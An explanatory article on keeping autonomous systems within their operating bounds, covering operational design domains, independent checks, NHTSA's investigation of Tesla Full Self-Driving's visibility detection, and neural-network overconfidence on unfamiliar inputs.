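# Self-assessment and external enforcement of an autonomous system's operating bounds

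## Two ways to keep a machine within its limits

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, automatic trains, and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands and contact other computers. Few such systems, if any, can work safely everywhere, so whoever approves one states the conditions in which it may act. These conditions are its *operating bounds*. They might limit a shuttle to one route through a town, a lane-keeping system to speeds up to 60 km/h, or a motorway feature to dry roads. For an AI agent, the bound is often a set of computers, such as the twelve machines on one test network.

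Two arrangements keep a system within its bounds. Under *self-assessment*, the system uses its own sensors, software or reasoning to determine whether it is still within them. For example, Tesla's Full Self-Driving uses its cameras to determine whether those same cameras can see well enough. Under *external enforcement*, a mechanism that does not rely on the system's own assessment checks the system against the bound and acts when the system reaches it. Examples include geofences (map boundaries that equipment enforces using a vehicle's measured position), railway signalling equipment, and sandboxes (restricted computing environments that limit which files, networks and programs an AI agent can reach). Many real arrangements combine the two, so it helps to examine each part separately.

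### Stating the limit

Road vehicles have the most developed vocabulary for operating bounds. An automated driving system's bounds are called its *operational design domain* (ODD), a term from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), or J3016. The standard defines the ODD as the conditions in which a particular driving feature is designed to operate, including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, finds this definition ambiguous and offers a mathematical version.

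Shakeri starts with a list of attributes of the surroundings, each with its possible values. Every combination of values together makes up the operational domain, and the ODD is the subset of combinations in which the vehicle can operate safely. Engineers pick out that subset with a finite list of statements, all of which have to hold at once. For an imaginary motorway system the list is:

road type = motorway, **and** pedestrian present = false, **and** speed < 60 km/h

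*ODD monitoring* then means checking whether the whole expression is true for the vehicle's current sensor readings. If it is, the vehicle is inside its ODD.

That last step can fail when the sensors are wrong. ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive development and testing, uses "operational domain" for the actual conditions in the world, and holds that a vehicle has left its ODD when those conditions fall outside the ones it was designed for. Shakeri's test uses measured values, so if the sensors misread the road, the expression can come out true for a vehicle that has already left its ODD, and nothing in the expression will reveal the error. Shakeri recognises that measurement needs safeguards against error and leaves them to further work.

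A second gap affects external enforcement just as much, because even a perfect enforcer applies only the limits that someone has specified. A vehicle may have no detector for smoke, and its specification may not mention smoke. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, any attribute the specification doesn't mention may take any value, so thick smoke counts as within bounds. ASAM concedes that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that can occur. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins warns that engineers may never consider a condition that the ODD leaves out, and that unanticipated hazards can follow.

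Regulators are starting to require manufacturers to define the limits of a system's operational design domain (ODD). The law firm Sidley describes a draft global technical regulation under which manufacturers would have to specify an ODD's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. A separate draft, UN Regulation 185 on the approval of automated driving systems, is further along. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

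### Limit, measurement, fallback

Hawkins asks a manufacturer to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Enforcement of any bound, on a road or in a computer network, has the same three parts. These are a declared limit, a measurement of the present state to compare with it, and a *fallback action*. The fallback action is what happens when the limit is reached, such as a warning, a handover to a person, a stop, or a blocked command.

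UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, combines operating limits, measurement by the car and a fallback. According to RDW's *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority, the first version of the regulation covered driving in one lane at up to 60 km/h, and a later version raised the maximum to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. While the system is active, it has to manage every situation, including failures, so the car has to do the measuring. As a fallback, the text reproduced by the industry information service MarkLines requires a safe handover to the driver and a system that can stop the car if the driver does not respond.

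Each of the three parts can be inside or outside the system, independently of the others. In the lane-keeping case, the speed limit comes from outside, the measurement is internal, and the fallback is first the driver's responsibility, then the system's if the driver does nothing.

A system can also hold and adjust its own declared limit. Colwell (2018), in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that a vehicle keep a working copy of its ODD and change it as its capabilities change, so that a car with a failed sensor might rule out night driving but continue by day. Colwell built a proof of concept on a research vehicle at the University of Waterloo. The approach makes good sense for tightening a limit, but it would be much less reassuring for loosening one, because the system would then be choosing the standard it assesses itself against. An outside party can prevent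 this by fixing the outermost limit and letting the system adjust its ODD only within it.

A vehicle that assesses its own limits can also use measurements from outside. CEDR, the association of European road directors, has worked on a framework in which roadside sensors and other outside sources supply data on ODD conditions that a vehicle cannot sense. The earlier the data arrives, the more ways the vehicle has to respond. ASAM also lists road operators who want to warn vehicles before they choose a route that will probably exceed their ODD. Both are still forms of self-assessment, because the vehicle decides how to respond and can ignore a warning and drive on. For external enforcement, the road operator would need some way to stop the vehicle.

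### How separate is the check?

External checks vary in their *independence*, meaning how little they share the sensors, software, power and assumptions of the system they check. Independence matters because of *common-cause failure*, where one event disables both the system and its check.

The least independent check is a routine in the same software. It is inexpensive and has access to all the system's data, but it also shares the system's errors. If the software has the wrong position, the routine compares that position with the correct boundary and finds no problem. An AI agent that reasons about whether its next command is allowed has the same weakness. If it is mistaken about where it is working, its judgement of whether it may work there will rest on that mistake.

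A separate unit on board offers better protection because it can survive a crash of the main software. NASA's geofence unit for drones, which is separate from the autopilot, is one example. Such a unit may still share the vehicle's battery or its view of positioning satellites. The separation can also be less complete than diagrams suggest. SAE International treats the driving automation system and the vehicle's other systems as distinct actors, but notes that in practice they may share hardware and software, including a processing module or operating code.

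Off-board equipment, such as a roadside radar, a track circuit or a firewall on another machine, shares the least with the system it checks. But being off board doesn't guarantee that a check is independent. Operators who watch a drone on a screen have no independent knowledge of its position if the screen shows data from the drone's own receiver. A useful question about any check is which single event would make both it and the system wrong.

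### What an outside instrument can measure

External enforcement works very well for bounds on properties such as position, speed and network address, which an instrument can read without information about what the system perceives or intends. Roadside radar measures a car's speed independently of the car's software, and a firewall can check a destination address against a list regardless of the agent's reason for connecting to it.

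Other bounds depend on perception or judgement. Hawkins separates limits on how reliably a vehicle can act, such as longer stopping distances on water or ice, from limits on how well it can understand its surroundings, such as cameras that work poorly in bright, oblique sunlight. An outside instrument can measure the angle of the sun, but whether a particular camera with a smeared lens can see a cyclist at eighty metres is much harder to determine from outside. For an AI agent, the corresponding problem is determining whether a target is real. If an agent may attack only simulated computers, a firewall can confine it to a range of addresses, but somebody still has to know that every machine in that range is a simulation.

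Shakeri's example shows how easily a measurable bound can turn into one that isn't. The plain-language version limits the system to motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", a legal fact that can be looked up on a map. The formal version turns this into an attribute that is false when no pedestrian is on the road, and checking that requires a sensor that recognises pedestrians. If a stranded driver stepped out of a car, the system could still satisfy the first version while breaking the second.

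Operators usually get around the problem by using a proxy. An operator who cannot measure whether a car's cameras see enough can forbid driving after dusk, or when a weather station reports visibility under 200 metres. Outside equipment can enforce these rules, but they are coarser than the original bound. They will keep the car idle on some nights when it could have driven safely, and allow it to drive on some clear afternoons when there is mud on the lens.

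Bounds also differ in whether the vehicle moves past them or conditions change around it. A car crosses the edge of a map by driving over it, and equipment can in principle stop it at the line. No barrier can keep fog from reaching a car, so the only protection is to notice the fog and react. A proposal to amend the UN guidance on automated driving, which appears under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would replace the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which seems to describe a car in fog more accurately.

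### Who has to notice, by level of automation

J3016 sorts driving features into six levels, which differ largely in who has to notice that the ODD is ending. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* describes how the standard divides roles, and ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a technically equivalent text, adds examples. In the table, a *minimal risk condition* is a stable state such as a stop in a safe place.

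| Level | Who must notice an ODD exit | Who carries out the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | No automated feature, so no exit to notice | The driver drives throughout |
| 1 and 2, driver assistance and partial automation | The driver, who supervises and decides when the feature should be on | The driver, immediately |
| 3, conditional automation | The system, before the limit arrives | A person in the car, after a timely request from the system |
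| 4, high automation | The system | The system, which brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition |
| 5, full automation | The system, though the only conditions outside its range are those no driver could manage | The system |

At Levels 1 and 2, the driver provides external enforcement by watching the road independently and taking over when necessary. From Level 3 upwards, the system must assess for itself whether it is within its limits. The same boundary appears in a UN regulation on driver assistance, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, which allows the driver to disengage from the driving task only with systems at Levels 3 to 5.

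Level 3 requires the most foresight from the system, because it has to recognize that it is about to exceed its limits while a person still has time to respond. The change need not look dangerous. ISO/SAE give the example of a traffic-jam feature that needs a human driver once the traffic clears. At Level 4, a dispatcher may still decide whether to start, verifying that the vehicle is ready and engaging the system, but nobody on board has to watch for anything once it is under way.

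The table describes duties and is not evidence of performance. SAE International specifies that a role is the *expected* role, so a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found that J3016 does not match what its users understand and need, but judged that a clearly better scheme would be hard to produce.

### When the cause of the exit also blinds the check

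Suppose a car leaves its ODD once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and that its check misses 1% of exits. (The figures are invented.) The quantity that matters is

unnoticed exits per hour = exits per hour × probability that the check misses, *given that an exit is happening*

Suppose a car leaves its limits once every 1,000 hours and its check misses 1% of those exits. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the exit, the rate of unnoticed exits is 1/1,000 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 hours. Now suppose fog causes every exit and also blinds the check half the time. The rate becomes 1/1,000 × 0.5, or one in 2,000 hours. Unnoticed exits are then fifty times as frequent as the car's specification sheet implies, even though no component has broken.

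The 1% miss rate may have been measured honestly. Suppose engineers stage 100 exits on a test track: 98 in clear air, where the car passes the edge of its map or exceeds its speed limit, and two in fog. The check catches all 98 and one of the two, so its detection rate is 99%. But that average depends on the mix of exits in the test, and the mix on the road is different. If fog causes every exit, the detection rate is 50%. If fog causes only one exit in ten and the check catches all the others, it still misses 5%, or one exit in 20,000 hours.

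Averaging over hours of operation hides even more. If 2,000 hours of driving include two foggy exits of an hour each and the check misses one, an engineer could truthfully report that the check works 99.95% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a second check. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of exits would let through one exit in ten million hours. If both use cameras and the same fog blinds both, the second adds nothing in fog, and the rate stays at one in 2,000 hours. Adding a roadside visibility sensor that misses 10% of exits, whether or not there is fog, lowers the rate to one in 20,000 hours. That result depends on fog not affecting the sensor, which a trial in clear weather cannot establish.

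## Tesla's Full Self-Driving and its check on camera visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and motorways, but as a Level 2 system it needs the driver's constant supervision. When fog, dust or glare makes the car's cameras unreliable, the software has to detect this from the images those same cameras produce and warn the driver. Fog could therefore also stop this check from working. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, calls the check FSD's *degradation detection system* and since October 2024 has been investigating crashes in which it may have failed.

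### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

Tesla's driver assistance used both cameras and radar until mid-2021, when Tesla began switching to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. Radar gives a coarse picture, but its radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than visible light does, and low sun doesn't affect it. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the investigation, Tesla developed degradation detection during the switch and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

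Electrek, an electric-car news site, reported that Tesla dropped radar against the advice of its own engineers, who had warned that cameras alone would be vulnerable to environmental interference. Tesla has also given NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA demands the emails, test records and safety assessments behind that document, because the document appears to bear on what Tesla understood about the limits of a vision-only system.

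Radar gave the car a second way to detect a stopped lorry, although it did not measure visibility itself. A radar echo that matched nothing in the camera image was weak evidence that the cameras had missed something, since bridges and signs also return echoes. Without radar, the software has to work out from a grey image whether the road is empty or fog is hiding a lorry. This is harder because neural networks can give confident answers about images unlike those in their training data.

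In its questions to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the training data and classification threshold of two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". This suggests that the check uses a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to score each image and triggers when the score passes a cutoff. A low cutoff causes warnings and needless braking on clear days, and a high one misses real fog. NHTSA also asks for a list of every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false alarms in poor visibility, along with any trade-offs Tesla saw. Tesla is probably under steady pressure to raise the cutoff, because drivers complain about false alarms straight away, while a miss usually goes unnoticed unless the car hits something.

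On 28 November 2023 a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. The victim was a pedestrian, according to Daily Journal's *US to probe Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ system after pedestrian killed*. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024 under a standing order that requires carmakers to report crashes involving driver assistance. The next day it began developing an update to the degradation detection system. NHTSA gives these dates but does not claim that the report prompted the update. The timing makes a connection likely, and in the July 2026 letter NHTSA asks Tesla for the reason behind each change and where that reason came from.

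### What the regulator found

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered an estimated 2,410,002 cars and described the problem as a failure of "system engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

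On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed that evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The new stage, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes the problem differently. In its opening summary, the alleged defect is that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. A Level 2 system may drive badly in fog and still be acceptable if it warns the driver in time, so NHTSA is now investigating whether FSD does this as well as how well it drives in fog.

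By March 2026 NHTSA had recorded nine incidents. Two were reported by the manufacturer, and seven came from mandatory crash reports or the media. NHTSA's table gives totals of two injury incidents, one injury and one death, so the fatal crash is probably one of the two injury incidents.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and the check on it had failed together, and an average detection rate does not show this kind of correlated failure.

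Tesla told NHTSA that the update may have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. "Affected" could mean that the driver would have avoided the crash, or only that an alert would have come half a second sooner without changing the outcome. Even if the update would have prevented all three, by Tesla's analysis it would not have changed the other six. NHTSA's concern covers both the original check and the updated version, and in March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

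The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

The nine crashes show that the check can miss ordinary visibility problems such as fog, but not how often it does. Investigators started from crashes, so their files include cases where the check failed but hardly any where it warned the driver in time. NHTSA has asked for FSD's monthly mileage, but this will be of limited help in estimating a failure rate because the totals don't separate foggy miles from clear ones. The agency has also requested counts of true and false alarms in the validation data, with the conditions of each test,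 which would be more useful for that estimate.

Tesla reports about 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, against about 660,000 for the average US driver, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), an article on the car site paultan.org. Nobody has independently audited these figures, and they combine miles driven in fog with miles driven in clear conditions.

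### How early a warning has to come

NHTSA's July 2026 letter breaks the warning into steps and asks how long each one takes. For each kind and severity of poor visibility in which FSD hands control to the driver, the agency wants four intervals:

- from when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
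- from first detection until the driver gets an alert;
- from the alert until FSD disengages.

It also requests a description of any slowing, braking or steering by the car at or before disengagement. The second and third intervals start at about the same time, so the delay before the driver learns anything is roughly the sum of the first and third.

A simple calculation shows how much time there is to share out. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to an alert, and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance it needs is

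speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 30 × 1.5 + 30² ÷ 14 = 45 + 64 ≈ 109 m

At 30 m/s the car covers 109 metres in about 3.6 seconds, so an alert has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. The next table shows what happens if the alert comes later, under the same assumptions.

| Alert comes this long before the obstacle | Distance left | Speed at impact |
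|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s or less | 45 m or less | 108 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 60 m | 95 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 75 m | 79 km/h |
| 3.0 s | 90 m | 59 km/h |
| 3.5 s | 105 m | 28 km/h |
| 3.64 s | 109 m | 0 |

A two-second warning reduces the impact speed by only 13 km/h. NHTSA's phrase "immediately before the crash" doesn't give a number of seconds, so the nine crashes can't be placed in the table. The agency has asked Tesla for the time between the last visibility alert and each crash, which would make it possible to place them.

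The system's own delays add to the distance needed. If it takes one second to recognise a dust cloud and another half second to alert the driver, the car travels 45 metres further. The cloud then has to come into view when the car is at least 154 metres, or 5.1 seconds, from the obstacle.

The calculation also shows why a car needs a check on visibility as well as a vehicle detector. If fog limits the cameras to 80 metres, they can't see a stopped lorry until it is 80 metres away, but the driver needs 109 metres. Even with a perfect detector, a warning triggered by the lorry would come too late, so the fog itself has to trigger the warning.

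Some of the assumptions behind the 109-metre stopping distance are optimistic. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs 139 metres, and a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s² raises the 109 metres to about 158. The figure is too high if the vehicle ahead is moving. If that vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, the closing speed is only 10 m/s and a gap of 22 metres is enough. The car can also reduce the distance needed by slowing down before it has confirmed a problem. At 20 m/s, with a 1.5-second reaction time, the stopping distance falls from 109 metres to 59, which is presumably why NHTSA asks what the car does before it disengages.

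The form of the alert affects how quickly a driver reacts. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why and what tests Tesla ran on the effect. A driver who glances at the screen will see a silent yellow message, but one watching the road may miss it, and one looking at a phone is even more likely to. The letter also includes a category for "Non-Driver Facing" visibility alerts. If a car generated such an alert before one of the crashes, the check worked but did not warn the driver.

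### Conditions the system cannot recognise

The next request is for Tesla to describe any reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. Tesla can't compile that list from FSD's records alone, because a condition the system fails to recognise triggers no alert, and the drive looks ordinary in the car's data. Tesla's engineers would have to compare the check's output with something else, such as video that people label afterwards, radar readings from a test car, or a crash.

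Any such list would also be incomplete, since it could contain only conditions that somebody had thought to test or that had already come up in a collision. It would still be valuable, because a driver or a regulator can enforce a limit from outside once they know what it is. For example, if Tesla found that the check misses airborne dust below a certain density, it could tell owners not to use FSD in dust at all.

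NHTSA defines "reduced visibility conditions" as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The limits therefore depend on the car, and the same mist could be within them for a car with new cameras but not for an older one. For this reason, NHTSA has asked for the greatest distances at which each version of the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. With those distances, an outsider could repeat the stopping calculation for each condition and find where the system cannot detect and classify objects 109 metres away.

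### Tesla's replies

Tesla has repeatedly said that cars with FSD cannot drive themselves and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. World Auto Forum's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts* reports that Tesla also pointed NHTSA to its owner's manual, which tells drivers that the vehicle is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant.

Driver supervision is a valuable check because the driver's eyes work independently of the car's cameras. A driver can usually see when fog is thick enough to block a camera's view, and one who is watching the road can brake without any alert.

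A driver can see fog but not how much it limits what the cameras can detect. In low sun, a visor may give the driver a clear view of a stopped lorry while glare washes out the camera image, so the driver has good reason to assume that the car has detected the lorry too. If FSD normally brakes at, say, 3 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s should start braking 150 metres from the lorry. Even an attentive driver can't notice that it has failed to brake until after that point, and must react by 109 metres to stop in time. That leaves 1.4 seconds to realise that the car isn't going to brake. This is consistent with NHTSA's view that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had inhibited FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene.

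Bright sun can also weaken Tesla's check on the driver. A cabin camera monitors whether drivers are paying attention, but Digital Trends (2026) notes that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not activate when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. People put on sunglasses in bright light, which is also when glare is most likely to blind the cameras that face the road. Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began to release in November 2026, may narrow this gap. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), monitoring is now available more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but Tesla has also made it less strict in the higher-speed driver profiles, where stopping distances are longest.

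Tesla's public statements also make it harder to rely on the driver. In May 2024, NHTSA told the company that its publicity conflicted with its manuals (Krisher, 2024, *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*). The July 2026 letter quotes fifteen examples and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". An owner who believed those posts would have no reason to switch FSD off in fog.

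Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique it calls *direct photon counting* eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The name appears to mean that the neural network receives the camera sensor's raw light readings, before the usual processing turns them into a picture for human eyes. That processing can flatten very bright areas to plain white, so the raw readings could well preserve the outline of a vehicle in front of a low sun. They cannot recover detail where the light has overwhelmed the sensor. They also offer no obvious solution to fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens.

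If the claim holds, the feature it describes would address one of the conditions under investigation. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind the claim, the hardware and software versions that have the feature, and Tesla's assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

The public record contains much more of NHTSA's side than of Tesla's. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to withhold the marked parts of its first reply. Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. The answer to the request about the four intervals and the unrecognised conditions was still due on 12 August. Tesla's answers do not appear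 to be public as of early December 2026.

There seems to have been no recall or closure by then either. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, if NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether the agency needs to force one. The August 2026 recall of nearly 3 million Teslas concerned a separate problem, doors that may be hard to open after a crash (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*).

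A software recall would not settle the question by itself. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the safeguards on Autopilot, its older driver assistance system. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, partly because cars with the fix had crashed.

The answer about driver responsibility also won't apply to the service Tesla is building, which has no drivers. Shepardson (2025) reported that NHTSA had asked how the company's planned robotaxis in Austin, Texas, would react to reduced visibility. A driverless car has to detect the fog itself and stop safely.

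### A limit checked against a map

Some operating limits, such as the type of road, do not depend on what the cameras can see. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways without crossing traffic, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and other carmakers add safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In October 2021 the NTSB was still criticising Tesla for not complying with its recommendations, according to *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential* (Mihalascu, 2021).

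General Motors built a restriction of this kind into Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system that it introduced in 2017. The car uses satellite navigation, among other things, to locate itself on a detailed map of the roads that General Motors has approved. On any other road, the driver cannot switch Super Cruise on. Tesla has presented the lack of any such restriction as an advantage. One of the posts in NHTSA's letter claims that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions".

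A map makes the timing problem much easier because the car can look up where the approved stretch ends long before it gets there. A warning one kilometre ahead gives the driver 33 seconds at 30 m/s, about nine times the minimum in the stopping calculation. Comparing the car's position with the map also works in fog, because fog doesn't change either one.

The check removes the need for the driver or the driving software to judge whether a road is suitable. It would still fail if the position were wrong or the map were out of date.

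NHTSA has asked for the location and road class of each of the nine crashes, which would show how many happened on roads that a map lock would have ruled out. A map can do little about the alleged defect itself. With a map and a clock, a car can predict when the evening sun will be low and straight ahead on a road that runs due west. It can't tell from them whether cloud is covering the sun, dirt on the windscreen is scattering the light, or a tractor has just raised dust from the next field. A weather service could add fog warnings for a whole district, but a fog bank may be only a few hundred metres long. On an approved motorway with the sun in its cameras, a car with Super Cruise passes the map check and must rely on its own sensors and its driver, as a Tesla does.

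## Neural networks' confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A car that judges visibility for itself uses neural networks, programs that learn from examples to turn an image into an answer such as "lorry" or "clear road". These networks usually give a confidence with each answer, but it often doesn't drop when the car meets something unlike its training data. A simple check on operating bounds, which lets the car drive while its confidence is high and warns the driver when it drops, fails in those cases.

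### From scores to a percentage

A *classifier* is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It gives every class a score, which can be any number, and the *softmax* formula turns the scores into percentages:

confidence in class k = e^(score of class k) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

If "lorry" scores 2 and "clear road" scores 0, the confidence in "lorry" is e² ÷ (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 88%.

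The classifier's percentages always add up to 100, so it must divide all its confidence among its classes, even if the image belongs to none of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell cats from dogs. It may label an airplane "dog" with high confidence because the picture happens to contain some feature that separates dogs from cats.

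Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. In a two-class image classifier, scores of −8 and −10 give the first class a probability of 88%, the same as scores of 10 and 8, though scores as low as −8 and −10 might be a sign that the image matches neither class.

So the 88% measures the network's confidence in one class relative to the others on the list, not how closely the image resembles the training data. An image can also be hard to classify when the conditions are familiar, such as one of a lorry half hidden behind a hedge on the kind of clear day common in the training set.

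Engineers can reasonably expect a network's confidence to be *calibrated*, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, engineers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. A network that is 90% confident about every image and right about 60% of them has an error of 0.30. The error is measured on a particular collection of images, so it can differ on another collection.

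### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of neural network makes predictions with almost 100% confidence on inputs extremely unlike its training examples. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

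A network with a single number x as its input is enough to see the effect. Suppose that all its training examples lie between 0 and 3, and that it computes

score of class A = max(0, x − 1), score of class B = max(0, 2 − x)

| x | Score of A | Score of B | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie, 50% |
| 3 (edge of the training data) | 2 | 0 | A, 88% |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | A, 99.3% |
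| 11 | 10 | 0 | A, 99.995% |
| −8 | 0 | 10 | B, 99.995% |

The network's confidence is low only around 1.5, where the classes meet. There are no training examples at 11, yet the network's confidence there is higher than anywhere in its training data.

The general proof follows the same idea. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From there, the score with the steepest slope increases its lead over the others at a constant rate, and softmax turns the widening gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes in the final region. Hein and colleagues think normal training would hardly ever violate that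 condition.

*Temperature scaling*, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't solve the problem. It divides every score by a constant that engineers choose using held-out familiar data. Dividing by 5 in the example lowers the confidence at x = 11 to 88%, but the confidence returns to 99.995% by x = 51.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel brightness is bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, and the evidence for them comes from experiments. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs from those classes and still 80% on pictures of house numbers. A confidence cutoff that accepted 95% of those photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

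They then trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over all ten classes whenever it received random noise, or the most misleading variation of it they could find. The share of house numbers that passed fell from 78% to 12%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. But the share stayed at about 71% for CIFAR-100, which contains photographs from a hundred other classes. A foggy road is probably more like the CIFAR-100 photographs, since it looks far more like a clear road than like noise.

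### Calibration as conditions get worse

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model learned from and the ones it now receives. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison of how well models stay calibrated as the shift grows. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blurring, at five intensities each to test images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also tested a text classifier on unfamiliar topics and an advertising model on inputs with some categories randomly replaced.

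The study compared a plain network with six alternatives, including temperature scaling and an ensemble, which combines the outputs of ten networks trained from different random starts. The table gives the expected calibration error over all the distorted image sets. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the sets met or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
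|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates both fell with every method as the test data became less like the training data. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted images, but did worse than other methods on more distorted ones. On the advertising data it was worse than no correction, with a median error of 0.113 against 0.097. Good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data.

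Ovadia and colleagues also tested networks on DNA sequences from both familiar and unfamiliar bacteria. Even with the best method, answers with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time, partly because any answer about unfamiliar bacteria counted as wrong.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models stayed far better calibrated than older ones on ImageNet-A, a deliberately hard set of photographs. On another unfamiliar set, the current models' calibration error was lower than on familiar images. This would make sense if they were underconfident on the familiar images, since unfamiliar inputs tend to push models toward overconfidence.

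Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Models that started from a foundation model (a large network with broad prior training) were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of these foundation-based models were the best calibrated. Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar images.

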